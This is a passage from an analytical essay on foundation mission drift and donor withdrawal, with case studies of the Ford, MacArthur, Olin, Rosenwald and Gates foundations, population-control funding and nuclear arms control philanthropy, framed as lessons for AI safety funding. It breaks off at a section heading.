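Conservative critics treat the resignation as proof that foundations betray their founders. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, holds that by 1977 the foundation had abandoned both Detroit and free enterprise. Joel Fleishman, a law professor at Duke University, rejects this in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* (2018), pointing out that nobody can depart from an intent the founders never stated. Henry Ford II appointed the committee that wrote the mission, and he helped choose the presidents who carried it out. Even Adam Meyerson, then president of the Philanthropy Roundtable, a mostly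 conservative association of donors, called it a case of donor neglect.

Fleishman seems right about intent, and the critics are right that the family lost control. In 1973 Henry Ford II told an interviewer that he still thought Gaither's report was good, but that "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board". That was in about 1950, more than twenty years before newspapers reported a rift. A grantee who took the 1976 letter as a warning would have been reacting to a loss of control that had already happened.

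### MacArthur: a founder who left the choice open

John D. MacArthur set up his foundation in 1970 and died in January 1978, leaving it about $1 billion but no programme. By the usual account, he told his trustees that he had worked out how to make the money and they would have to work out how to spend it.

The trustees therefore had to decide everything, and they quarrelled. MacArthur's son Roderick backed a proposal for unrestricted grants to unusually creative people, which became the MacArthur Fellowships in 1981. In 1984 he sued his fellow trustees over how they were running the foundation, and he died later that year. The board then added subjects that suited its members and successive presidents, including the nuclear programme that later made the foundation so important to arms control.

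MacArthur asked his trustees for nothing in particular, so nobody can accuse them of going against his wishes. This freedom lets trustees take up a neglected subject, but it also lets them drop it, and researchers cannot then appeal to the founder's wishes. An open mandate is therefore a reason to think a donor more likely to change course, even when its current staff are devoted to the work.

### Rosenwald and Olin: closing on purpose

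Julius Rosenwald, who built up the retailer Sears, Roebuck, ordered his foundation's trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He made the general case for such deadlines in a 1929 *Atlantic Monthly* article, *Principles of Public Giving*. He thought that future generations would be rich enough to meet their own needs and would understand them better than any dead donor. He also expected old foundations to become bureaucratic and perfunctory. He died in 1932, and his fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline.

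Rosenwald's fund is best known for helping to build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South. The buildings cost about $28.4 million, of which Rosenwald and his fund paid some $4.4 million (15%), taxpayers paid about $18.1 million and Black communities raised $4.7 million. Because local authorities owned the schools and paid the teachers, the schools stayed open after the fund stopped its building programme in 1932, although Southern states went on spending far less on them than on schools for white children. The fund's fellowships for writers, artists and scholars ended because no other organisation took them over.

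John M. Olin, a manufacturer of chemicals and ammunition, chose the same remedy and told his trustees to liquidate his foundation within their working lifetimes. James Piereson, who ran the Olin Foundation for many years, recalled that Henry Ford II's resignation had convinced Olin that people who did not share his principles would eventually take over his money too. Fleishman thinks Olin learned this lesson from a myth about Ford, but the fear was still reasonable. Olin died in 1982, and the foundation closed in 2005 after giving away about $370 million.

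One of the Olin Foundation's favourite subjects was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, for example by asking whether a liability rule gives companies the right incentive to prevent accidents. Jane Mayer's *Dark Money* (2016) reports that Olin spent $68 million on the field and, between 1985 and 1989, paid 83% of the cost of all law-and-economics programmes in American law schools. An 83% share gives a concentration index between 0.69 and 0.72, well above the 0.51 calculated for AI safety in 2025. With funding that concentrated, the field could have been expected to suffer badly when Olin left.

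Law and economics survived the end of the Olin Foundation's funding, and Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) helps to explain why. Henry Manne, a law professor, began by teaching economics to law professors and judges in short courses, and spent years looking for a university that would give him a secure home. Olin supported him but put increasing sums into programmes at Harvard, Yale, Chicago and other leading schools. A Harvard professor of law and economics had tenure and a Harvard salary, and taught students who became professors elsewhere. Olin's money paid for fellowships, seminars and research time. When it stopped, the programmes lost income but few people lost their jobs, and Harvard and Stanford, among others, kept their centres.

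Manne's courses also had effects that no later exit could undo. Almost half of federal judges attended his two-week course for them. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) compared judges' rulings before and after the course and found that attendance led them to use more economic language, rule more often against regulators and impose longer sentences.

Closing kept Olin's money from drifting from his aims, but the field still moved away from them. Many scholars who now use economics to study law have no attachment to Olin's politics, and some use it to argue for more regulation. A donor who wants ideas to survive has to let universities take them over, and so gives up control of them. Law and economics survived this way because law schools already existed, charged tuition fees and were willing to hire its scholars. A field made up of independent organisations that pay their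 staff from grants would have much less to fall back on if its donors left.

### Whether foundations should outlive their founders

Defenders of donor intent argue that it keeps trustees accountable. Trustees did not earn the money, and they answer to neither voters nor customers. If they may also ignore the founder, their own preferences are the only standard left. Founders who expect this will hesitate to give, or will set terms as rigid as Beryl Buck's. Researchers also benefit if trustees keep a founder's promises after the founder dies, because a young scientist cannot build a career on a board's changing tastes.

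Defenders of trustees' freedom answer that founders cannot foresee which problems will matter. Rosenwald collected examples of old bequests that had outlived their purpose, such as a St Louis fund for travellers heading west, who stopped coming once the frontier had closed. Freedom to adapt also helps new fields start. If every foundation had to keep to the causes its founder knew, almost no money from twentieth-century fortunes could reach AI safety. Fleishman adds that many of the largest and most admired foundations have not really departed from their founders' wishes, and that a century of their achievements outweighs one resignation.

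Spending down avoids the quarrel by leaving no foundation to drift. It also allows more spending each year. A foundation with $1 billion that earns 5% a year after inflation can spend $50 million a year for ever, or about $80 million a year for twenty years and then close. The faster spending is worthwhile if the problem will be much worse, or much harder to solve, after those twenty years. The investor Warren Buffett gave another reason in *Warren Buffett's 2006 Shareholder Letter*, published in early 2007. He wrote that the future will have serious problems but also many people richer than today's rich, who can judge at first hand which organisations deserve money. He thought living donors would choose better than "a decedent six feet under" who had settled the matter decades earlier.

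Buffett's reply works better for charity in general than for a single field. New fortunes will certainly appear, but their owners may not care about arms control or pandemics, and the organisations that did the work may have closed before one of them does. Fleishman similarly warns that without permanent foundations America would lose its capacity to start and nurture new institutions. Still, a closing date lets everyone plan ahead, which neither rigid intent nor free trustees can offer. In Renz and Wolcheck's survey of family foundations, *Perpetuity or Limited Lifespan* (2009), 63% expected to last indefinitely, 12% planned to close and the rest had not decided.

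A funder's doctrine matters less to the people in a field than whether a university, a government or another donor will employ them when the funding ends. The teachers in Rosenwald's schools and the professors Olin funded had such employers.

### How often purposes change

The dispute depends partly on how often foundations abandon their founders' aims. Economists who study whether donors should give now or invest and give later call this value drift and consider it a drawback of waiting. Philip Trammell's *Discounting for Patient Philanthropists* (2020) adds the yearly chance of drift to the rate at which a patient donor should discount the future. Founders Pledge's *Investing to Give* (2020) names drift as one of the main risks of delay, and in 2021 the organization set up a fund with rules meant to reduce the risk of drift.

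The arithmetic is simple. Let r be the yearly investment return after inflation and d the yearly chance that the money passes to purposes the founder would not have wanted. A dollar kept for t years grows to (1 + r)ᵗ and is still serving the founder's purpose with probability (1 − d)ᵗ. Waiting therefore pays, on average, if

(1 + r)(1 − d) > 1

With r at 5%, as in the table, the break-even value of d is about 4.8% a year. This calculation leaves out whether the problem is more urgent now, which can easily matter more than either rate. It also treats drift as all or nothing, although most foundations change only part of what they do.

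| Yearly chance of drift | Purpose unchanged after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Expected value to the founder of $1 kept for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88% | 78% | 61% | $8.90 |
| 2% | 60% | 36% | 13% | $4.20 |
| 5% | 28% | 8% | under 1% | $0.90 |

A foundation would have an excellent chance of keeping its purpose for half a century at the rate in the top row and almost none at the rate in the bottom row, so the choice of rate matters a lot. The evidence for any of these rates is poor. A few informal counts exist for individuals. Joey Savoie, who founds charities, reported in *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) that more than half of the 38 committed donors he had known in 2013 had dropped out about five years later. That implies a rate near 15% a year, but the sample is one person's acquaintances, and most of them had no board, staff or endowment to hold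 them to their plans. Writers on the subject generally assume that institutions drift much more slowly, at a few per cent a year or less.

One foundation's history is too little evidence to estimate how often foundations change purpose. If we count 1949 as the Ford Foundation's only change of purpose in the 90 years since 1936, the best estimate is 1.1% a year, but the usual 95% confidence interval for a single event runs from about 0.03% to about 6%. That range includes rates at which a founder should be willing to wait a century before spending and rates at which waiting loses money. Fleishman would count no departure, since the founders had stated no aim, while the foundation's critics would count several.

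Adding more foundations would narrow the range but not remove the bias, because historians write about large and famous foundations, especially those with a quarrel to describe. Foundations that quietly kept their purpose get little attention, and those that closed produce no further data. Even a good estimate of d would miss much of the risk to a research field, because a foundation can stay faithful to its founder's broad aim and still stop funding the field. The trustees of a foundation for "the public welfare" could replace all its programmes without drifting from that aim.

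### Founders who change their own minds

A foundation can change course for reasons other than its founder's death, as Buffett's dealings with the Gates Foundation show. In June 2006 he earmarked 10 million shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, for the foundation, to be paid at 5% of the remaining balance each year, according to The New York Sun's *Buffett Bets on Gates*. His conditions were that Bill or Melinda Gates stay alive and active in the foundation, that his gifts remain charitable in law, and that the foundation spend each gift on top of its normal payout. He called the pledge irrevocable, but newspapers noted at the time that the terms could change when he died, according to California Healthline's *Buffett Announces Donation to Gates Foundation*.

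Buffett gave the foundation about $48 billion over the next twenty years. He resigned as a trustee in 2021, saying his goals were entirely in step with the foundation's. In November 2023 he wrote in a Berkshire Hathaway news release that the 2006 pledges would continue until his death. In 2024 he announced that the foundation would get nothing after his death, and that his three children would jointly control a trust for the rest of his wealth. In July 2026, at 95, he gave about $6 billion to four family foundations and nothing to the Gates Foundation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*).

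If Buffett gives 5% of the remaining earmarked shares each year, the fraction left after n gifts is 0.95ⁿ. After adjusting for a 50-for-1 share split in 2010, this formula predicts a 2025 gift of 9.43 million shares, exactly the number Fortune (2025) reported. After twenty gifts, 36% of the earmarked shares remained, worth nearly $90 billion at the July 2026 price. The next gift would have been about 9 million shares, or roughly $4.5 billion, half of what the Gates Foundation spends in a year. Buffett gave almost exactly that many shares to the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, which is best known for funding reproductive health.

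The decision followed the release of US government files about Bill Gates's meetings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Nobody has accused Gates of taking part in Epstein's crimes, and he has called the meetings a grave error of judgement. Buffett said in March 2026 that there had been a lot he didn't know, and that he would wait and see. Stopping the gifts can be defended as a correction, since a donor who learns something troubling about an institution should not have to keep funding it because of a promise he made with less information. It can also be seen as a betrayal, since Buffett had used the word "irrevocable", Gates was alive and still chaired the foundation, and the people who depend on its vaccines and clinics had done nothing wrong. Both arguments have force. The gifts stopped in July, less than three years after Buffett's assurance that they would last for life.

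The foundation absorbed the loss because it had another donor, Gates. In May 2025 he had announced that he would put almost all his wealth into it, spend more than $200 billion over twenty years and close it on 31 December 2045. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the fixed date replaced a plan to close within twenty years of his death, and the original charter had set the closure several decades after the founders' deaths. Gates wanted to spend faster while there were so many opportunities, and to give the foundation's partners more certainty. AP (2025) put the existing endowment at $77 billion. The legal minimum payout on that would be about $3.9 billion a year, and the foundation was spending roughly $9 billion.

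Setting the date so far ahead gives global health researchers nearly two decades to find other support, far more than most grantees get, but that support may not exist. Gates acknowledged that rich countries were cutting aid by tens of billions of dollars and that no philanthropic organisation could fill the gap.

Buffett has also brought his own schedule forward. In his shareholder letter for 2006, he planned for his estate to distribute the money within ten years of closing, and he thought it very unlikely that he would materially change his mind. He now wants all his Berkshire shares to reach the family foundations by the end of 2034, according to a July 2026 Berkshire Hathaway release. Because his children Susie, Howard and Peter are 73, 71 and 68, he wants them to handle the money before the three successors he has chosen have to take over. He gave the four foundations about $11.4 billion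 in 2026, according to *Warren Buffett, 96, is giving away billions faster* (Borrelli, 2026).

Borrelli puts his remaining fortune at about $159 billion. Handing that over in eight years means transferring nearly $20 billion a year, more than twice what the Gates Foundation spends. If his children spend the money as it arrives, a field that one of them takes up could gain a dominant donor within a year or two, and would have to plan from the start for that donor's departure.

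## Population control: donors who built a field and then changed its purpose

Population control was an attempt, mostly between the 1950s and 1980s, to slow world population growth by spreading contraception in poor countries. American donors paid for the early research and organisations, then persuaded governments to pay for much more. The field's leading donor changed his mind in 1974, while he was still in charge. Twenty years later the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, which had built the field with him, helped pay for the campaign that gave it a new purpose.

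### A science with its problem already chosen

The first donors to demography, the statistical study of populations, wanted it to help reduce poverty. The newspaper owner Edward Scripps came back from Asia convinced that overpopulation caused the poverty he had seen there, and in 1922 he set up the first population research centre in the United States, at Miami University in Ohio. After his death the Milbank Memorial Fund, a public-health charity in New York, became the main sponsor. Its leaders hoped that birth control would reduce poverty but had little evidence for this, so they funded researchers who might find some. In the 1930s they sponsored a professional association, the subject's first journal and the Office of Population Research at Princeton, which ran the first graduate programme. Merchant (2021), in *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World*, reconstructs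 this history from the papers of the demographers and their patrons.

Princeton's director, Frank Notestein, and his colleague Kingsley Davis did not at first think population growth was itself the problem. In their theory of the demographic transition, a country's death rate falls as it modernises and its birth rate follows later, so its population grows fast for a while and then settles. They argued that colonial rule had brought some public health without industry, leaving many countries stuck in the fast-growing stage. They recommended independence and development aid.

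In 1944 the Rockefeller Foundation replaced Milbank as the Princeton office's largest funder. Social scientists close to the foundation doubted that independence and aid would bring birth rates down, and by 1948 Notestein was arguing that population growth itself kept farming countries poor. Merchant thinks he was probably responding to his new patron's doubts, which she infers from the timing and from letters in the foundation's files. Notestein may have had other reasons, since death rates in Asia were falling unusually fast after the war. But his shift resembles what Pfeffer and Salancik found among companies, which complied without being ordered to.

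### The Population Council and its backers

John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a grandson of the oil magnate, wanted to work on contraception as well as statistics, but his fellow trustees at the Rockefeller Foundation would not commit much money to it. In 1952 he founded the Population Council with Notestein's help. He gave it $100,000 of his own money at first and $1.25 million soon afterwards, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller III Births the Population Council*. His family's other foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, added almost $500,000 in 1955, according to the fund's *Population Council*. Ford gave $600,000 and then $1.4 million.

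Ford therefore supplied 52% of that $3.85 million. The concentration index for these gifts is 0.41, or 0.50 if Rockefeller and the family fund count as one donor, which is close to the figure for AI safety in 2025. The list of gifts is incomplete, but Ford's grants made up more than 40% of the Council's budget between 1954 and 1968, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Women's Rights in the Population Field*.

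Ford's officials did not see themselves as building a field. Oscar Harkavy, who later ran the foundation's population programme, notes that two of them wrote reviews of the division that had made the first grants, and both left out population. One was Bernard Berelson, who later became president of the Population Council.

The Council mattered most in research that few others would fund. Harkavy, in *The Population Movement Flourishes* (1995), reports that in the late 1950s research on human reproduction received $215,000 from the Council and about $300,000 from the US government, with roughly half of the government money going to pregnancy and maternal health. The Council was therefore probably outspending the federal government on research that might lead to a new contraceptive.

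In the early 1960s the Council paid for the development of the Lippes Loop, a plastic intrauterine device (IUD) that cost pennies and stayed in place until someone removed it. The Loop's official purpose was to help couples have the small families they wanted, but a participant at one Council conference saw another advantage in that "once the damn thing is in the patient cannot change her mind".

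Ford meanwhile paid for population centres at the universities of Pennsylvania, Michigan, Chicago and North Carolina, where up to half the students came from abroad. The donors wanted governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America to hear about population from their own experts. Mercedes Concepcion's career shows how well this plan could work. She was teaching statistics in Manila when the Council offered her a fellowship, and she took a doctorate at Chicago. In 1964 Ford founded a population institute at the University of the Philippines and made her its director. In 1968 President Marcos appointed her to lead a committee on population. It recommended a national family-planning programme, which he signed into law in 1971. Most of the programme's money came from the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the United Nations.

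The Council also used surveys to persuade governments. By 1970 researchers had run about 400 of them in at least fifty countries, asking women what they knew about contraception and whether they approved of it, and the Council presented the proportion who approved as evidence of demand. The questions were vague, and interviewers sometimes steered people towards a usable answer. Merchant concludes that real demand was higher than the Council had privately expected, but almost certainly lower than its surveys indicated.

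### How governments came to pay

The economic argument for population control began with *The Population Bomb*, a pamphlet that Hugh Moore, who had made his fortune from the Dixie Cup, sent to businessmen and diplomats in 1954. It warned that population growth would spread poverty and communism and eventually lead to nuclear war. The pamphlet convinced Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, who wanted a version he could show to the leaders of poor countries without insulting them. Notestein replied that he had no evidence that population growth prevented development, so Black arranged for the World Bank to give Princeton a grant to produce that evidence.

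In 1958, Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover published projections of India's population and economy over thirty years under several birth rates. If births fell by half, income per head came out 40% higher. They assumed that extra people would add too little to national income to make up for having to divide it among more people. They also assumed that smaller families would save more, which would raise investment. These assumptions guaranteed that lower birth rates would lead to higher income per head. If a country's income is the same and its population is a fifth smaller, income per head is 25% higher by division alone. The study did not show that population growth stops an economy from growing, but Coale later presented it as evidence that high fertility was "an impediment if not a total barrier" to development.

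Moore also sent his pamphlet to General William Draper, whose commission was reviewing military aid for President Eisenhower. In 1959 the commission recommended helping poor countries reduce their birth rates. The Catholic bishops had announced that they would oppose any such programme, and Eisenhower left the work to private philanthropy. Weisbrod would predict roughly this outcome for a service that many voters want and many others reject.

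Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought science should have decided the matter. After he left the White House in 1961, he arranged for the National Academy of Sciences to study world population at the Population Council's expense. He had already decided that the study would support Draper. In its 1963 report, the Academy called population growth the main barrier to economic development, and Kennedy announced that the United States would help any country that asked. USAID's population budget rose from $10 million in 1965 to nearly $125 million in 1972, more than thirty times the Council's founding gifts. In 1969, after Rockefeller lobbied for it, the United Nations set up a population fund, and the United States paid for most of it in its early years. By 1974, 125 countries had government family-planning programmes.

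This broadly matches the handover from donor to public that Rob Reich recommends. But the donor had paid for the report that persuaded the public's representatives, and the report's organiser had settled on its conclusion before the panel met. Funding shifted from foundations to taxpayers more because of politics than new evidence.

### Rockefeller changes his mind

Berelson and two dozen other experts, all men, met in May 1973 at a Rockefeller Foundation villa on Lake Como. Only two of them came from the countries whose birth rates they were discussing. That year Rockefeller hired Joan Dunlop, a women's health advocate, to give him a fresh view of the subject. She recalled telling him that a few men "control all the money and the ideas in this field". The Rockefeller Archive Center's account relies mainly on Rockefeller's papers and on interviews Dunlop gave thirty years later, so it probably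 reflects her view of events more than Berelson's.

At the United Nations World Population Conference in Bucharest in August 1974, the American delegation hoped for commitments to smaller families. Delegates from newly independent countries objected that rich countries were interfering and that poverty had more to do with the world economy than with family size, and they added more than 300 amendments to the draft plan. Karan Singh, who represented India, summed up their complaint as "development is the best contraceptive". Feminists objected that the draft neglected women.

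Berelson had drafted a speech for Rockefeller that concentrated on birth rates. Rockefeller instead gave one written by Dunlop and Adrienne Germain, another women's health advocate. In it he called for a "deep and probing reappraisal" of population work and for urgent attention to the role of women. Sheldon Segal, the Council's head of medical research, felt that Rockefeller had betrayed his colleagues. Berelson resigned almost immediately, citing ill health, and wrote at length about the danger that the Council would lose sight of population. Rockefeller gave up the chairmanship too, but in 1976 he and Dunlop chose the next president, George Zeidenstein, against the advice of Berelson and Harkavy. Zeidenstein was a self-described feminist who had run Ford's office in Bangladesh.

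The founder himself changed course, so this was not a case of donor succession. Moral and political criticism persuaded him, and it reached him through an adviser he had hired to question the consensus. Evidence probably played a smaller part, although the old approach already had serious critics. Kingsley Davis had argued in 1967 that handing out contraceptives would not lower birth rates far unless people wanted smaller families. Latin American economists had attacked the Coale–Hoover argument in the same period.

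The worst abuses came after Rockefeller's speech. Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in India in June 1975. In April 1976 her health minister, Karan Singh, announced a population policy that allowed states to make sterilisation compulsory. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in the following year, many of them under threat of losing pay or public services. Matthew Connelly's history *Fatal Misconception* (2008) recounts how Robert McNamara, the World Bank's president, visited in November 1976 and praised the government's resolve. Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, largely because of the Emergency.

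Rockefeller's reappraisal could not prevent this, because governments now ran the programmes. Merchant finds that India and China increased coercion for domestic reasons even as they rejected population control as a remedy for inequality between countries. A private donor can correct the organisations that still depend on it. By 1975 the Population Council still depended on Rockefeller, but the Indian health ministry had its own budget and foreign aid.

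Rockefeller died in a car crash in July 1978. The Council kept its new direction because he had already changed its leadership, and Zeidenstein stayed until 1992. A founder who wants a change of direction to outlast him can probably do more by choosing the next president than by writing a memorandum.

### Ford leaves birth rates behind

Ford's retreat took longer and had several causes. Wooster, in *Ford Foundation*, a hostile history published by the Catholic campaign group C-Fam, argues that from 1965 to 1974 Ford deliberately put the private organisations it had built under the leadership of national and international agencies. Once those agencies were paying, Ford's money mattered less. Ford's population work then shrank along with the rest of the foundation when it made cuts in the mid-1970s.

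In 1968 Harkavy and two colleagues wrote that a foundation concerned with human welfare must give high priority to reducing fertility. Ford changed the programme's purpose after José Barzelatto, a doctor from the World Health Organization, took it over in 1989 and recruited Margaret Hempel. In 1991 they published a strategy that put reproductive health at its centre, and they moved money from demography and contraceptive development to research on sexuality, AIDS and the position of women. New staff made the decision, but women at Ford and women's groups outside it had been pressing for the change since the 1970s.

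In 1963 the Academy had called population growth the main barrier to development. By 1986, when its National Research Council published a new study, research showed that the effect of growth depends on a country's institutions and its place in the world economy. This also gave Ford's staff less reason to defend birth-rate targets, though they justified their strategy mainly by women's needs.

In 1994 the United Nations held another population conference, in Cairo. Ford spent $5.5 million on activities connected with it, the Rockefeller Foundation $1.8 million and the MacArthur Foundation $1.5 million, which made Ford's share of the three foundations' spending 63%. The money paid for women's groups from many countries to attend the preparatory meetings, where governments drafted most of the conference's programme. At the conference, 179 governments approved the programme, which replaced the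 aim of lowering birth rates with reproductive health and women's rights.

Elkind (2015), in *How Foundations' Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement*, examined 8,103 grants that five foundations made between 1990 and 2005, and interviewed their staff. She concludes that the foundations' help was instrumental at critical moments, including when they helped the movement gain access to the United Nations, though they were not the most important actors. Two of the five actively promoted the movement's way of seeing the problem, while the other three resisted it but inadvertently helped to spread it. The $8.8 million spent on Cairo was tiny beside what governments were spending on family planning, but it changed the document that guided government budgets.

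### What survived

The university centres did well. The US National Institutes of Health set up a centre for population research in 1968 and during the 1970s became the main supporter of demography at American universities. Princeton, Pennsylvania, Michigan and North Carolina still have their centres. Demographers could move to other subjects because their techniques for estimating births and deaths also serve research on ageing, migration and health, which governments have their own reasons to fund. The centre that Scripps founded to study overpopulation, for example, now studies old age.

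Some institutes abroad also passed to governments. The United Nations opened one at Chembur, in Bombay, in 1956 with the Council's money. It is now the International Institute for Population Sciences, which is supported by India's health ministry and carries out the country's national family health surveys.

The Population Council kept going by adding donors. The Mellon Foundation says it gave the Council $3 million over three years in 1985, and Hewlett, Packard and Gates came later. In 2014 the Council spent $87 million. It no longer presents itself as an organisation for reducing population growth, so it survived partly through mission drift, though its founder had started that drift. Berelson would have counted the result as a loss, since he wrote to Rockefeller that things had changed "in your view for the better, in my view for the worse".

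Milbank's journal, *Population Index*, closed in 1999, but *Population and Development Review*, which the Council launched in 1975, is still one of the main journals in the subject. Its first volume carried a long analysis of what had gone wrong at Bucharest, so the Council was soon publishing criticism of the cause it had been founded to promote.

Organisations that relied on aid budgets found governments less dependable than they had hoped. Hostility to family planning declined in many poor countries over time but grew in the United States, according to *World Population Growth, Family Planning, and American Foreign Policy* (1995). In 1984 the Reagan administration barred aid to foreign groups that performed or promoted abortion, and from 1986 it gave nothing to the UN population fund. Clinton restored the money in 1993. Moving from foundation to government funding had protected the field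 when its first donor changed its mind, but it also made the field's funding depend on elections.

### Cordelia Scaife May

Cordelia Scaife May, an heir to the Mellon banking fortune, knew the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger from childhood and gave generously to Planned Parenthood. She also loved birds and wild places and thought that too many people would destroy them. As American birth rates fell, most environmental groups dropped the subject of population, but May turned to immigration, which had come to account for a larger share of population growth. She became a key backer of John Tanton, a Michigan eye doctor who founded a network of groups to restrict immigration.

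May died in January 2005 and left more than $400 million to the Colcom Foundation, which she had set up in 1996. In the decade to 2013, Colcom gave more than $76 million to groups that wanted less immigration. It was the cause's largest donor and supplied about half of the $5.6 million annual budget of the Federation for American Immigration Reform (FAIR), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Late heiress' anti-immigration efforts live on* (2013). In the year to June 2024, it gave FAIR another $2.6 million, according to its *Return of Private Foundation*. That year FAIR, its legal affiliate and two other restrictionist organisations, NumbersUSA and the Center for Immigration Studies, received $9.7 million, or 44% of all Colcom's grants. Much of the rest went to parks, rivers and museums around Pittsburgh.

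It isn't obvious that this was a change of purpose. May worried throughout her life about the number of people, and Colcom's vice-president told the newspaper that nobody wants a country of a billion. Opponents point to the people her money supported. Before her death Colcom had given more than $200,000 to Samuel Francis, a columnist who opposed "all efforts to mix the races of mankind". Defenders of donor intent see Colcom as a success, because nearly twenty years after her death it was still paying for the causes she had chosen, and its assets, at $523 million, were larger than what she left, before adjusting for inflation.

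Since May's death, her foundation, Colcom, has funded the restrictionist groups more steadily than Rockefeller funded population control during his life. FAIR received almost as many dollars from Colcom in 2024 as in 2013. The disadvantage is that May can't reconsider, and her trustees could do so only by departing from wishes she had made unusually clear.

### How far the donors made the science

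Historians agree about most of the payments but disagree about their effects. John and Pat Caldwell, the Australian demographers who wrote *Limiting Population Growth and the Ford Foundation Contribution* (1986), credit the foundations with building research and training that countries later needed. Harkavy writes as an insider who thought the population problem was real. Donald Critchlow's *Intended Consequences* (1999) is mainly about how a small group of well-connected philanthropists and businessmen won over politicians in Washington. Connelly stresses that the agencies involved answered to nobody in particular.

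Merchant goes furthest, objecting that earlier historians, including Connelly, write as though demographers found a danger and programmes followed, when businessmen and philanthropists raised the alarm first. Her case is strongest on economics. Black asked for evidence that Notestein said did not exist, then paid for a study that produced a simulation, which other people cited as proof. Her case is weaker on population growth itself, because the world's population did double between 1950 and 1987, though the data for many countries were poor. The donors did not invent that growth, but they promoted an explanation of poverty that went well beyond the evidence.

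The donors could not control everyone they paid, either, and they had more power over which findings reached presidents than over what demographers found. Carmen Miró was directing the Santiago institute, which also had the Council's support, when she argued in 1974 that population policy could not be separated from development.

On this evidence, Rockefeller's change of course looks like a correction. It weakened a circle that had stopped listening to its critics and put people in charge who cared whether women had consented to treatment. But Berelson's side has a serious answer. Many women wanted contraceptives and could not get them, and a broad programme of health and rights may serve them worse than a narrow one that gets contraceptives to them. In Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, researchers began in 1977 to bring contraceptives to women's homes in some villages and not others,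 and birth rates in the villages they visited soon fell to about a quarter below those in the rest. In the decade after Cairo, aid for family planning fell while aid for HIV rose sharply. Some of that shift was a response to the HIV epidemic, but the loss of urgency about birth rates probably contributed.

The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that birth rates differ between countries mostly because women want different numbers of children, which would make the supply of contraceptives much less important for population growth. Harkavy records that Lawrence Summers had to take his name off that article because he had joined the Clinton administration, which supported family planning. A field that no longer depends on its founding donor can still face pressure from governments.

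The most defensible reading is that dropping birth-rate targets corrected a real abuse, but giving the supply of contraceptives lower priority at the same time did some damage, mostly to poor women. The correction was slow. Critics inside the field had published their main objections by the late 1960s, but Rockefeller accepted much of the criticism in 1974, and Ford did not rewrite its strategy until 1991.

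## Nuclear arms control after its largest funder left

Population control kept most of its income when its first donors changed course, because governments were funding it by then. In nuclear arms control, governments negotiate the treaties and employ the inspectors, but the researchers and campaigners who question nuclear policy from outside government depend mainly on grants. In early 2021 their largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, told them it was leaving the field, and they had no comparable government funding to fall back on.

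### What the foundations built

MacArthur started its peace and security programme in 1984, largely because one trustee, Jerome Wiesner, wanted it. Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and he recruited the first director, Ruth Adams, from the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss weapons. The trustees debated whether to fund work on nuclear weapons alone or on the causes of war in general, and settled on a flexible remit. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, the money went to journalists, lawyers, biologists and activists as well as academics. One grant paid for American scientists to board a Soviet warship armed with cruise missiles and take measurements alongside Soviet colleagues. John Holdren, then a trustee, doubted that anyone else would have funded the trip. Over four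 decades MacArthur made nearly 2,000 grants worth about $550 million.

Two other funders worked alongside it. The Carnegie Corporation of New York began working on nuclear risk in the early 1980s, and the sculptor Sally Lilienthal started the Ploughshares Fund in her San Francisco living room in 1981, as Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) recounts.

Michael Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, credits foundations with much of what arms control achieved. Academics worked out its theory around the start of Kennedy's presidency, non-governmental groups called for deep cuts before Ronald Reagan did, and a treaty to end nuclear testing would have been inconceivable without outside pressure. He also counts among the achievements the fact that no nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945. MacArthur supported both Krepon's think tank, the Stimson Center,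 and his book on the subject. Some of his examples predate MacArthur's programme by twenty years, so they are better evidence for the value of outside experts than for that of this donor.

The best-documented case is the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution had drawn up much of the plan with foundation money. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, traced the foundations' role mostly from Carnegie's own reports and the recollections of people involved, who had some reason to credit the foundations generously. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy* also gives Carnegie the biggest role, though partly because its records were the easiest to get. MacArthur and the W. Alton Jones Foundation made relevant grants too. Kennette Benedict,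 who directed MacArthur's programme from 1987 to 2005, connects this work with the fall in the world's warheads from 68,000 to about 12,700. That seems to overstate its effect, because many of those weapons would probably have been retired anyway after the Cold War ended.

*Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025), a study funded by Carnegie, gives the most sceptical assessment. Onderco and a colleague interviewed more than 40 people, most of them from campaign groups, think tanks and foundations. He concludes that such groups do "not really" reduce the risk of nuclear use directly, though he credits them with building networks and bringing in new people and ideas. Among the interviewees, campaigners for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, were delighted with their success. Americans who had worked on treaties with Russia and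 the nuclear deal with Iran were despondent because those agreements were falling apart.

Other donors had already left the field. Ford and W. Alton Jones withdrew in the 1990s after deciding that grants could no longer change much policy. The Hewlett Foundation returned after 2007, when four senior American statesmen called for a world without nuclear weapons and quick gains looked possible. It left again when measurable progress did not follow.

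### How much MacArthur paid for

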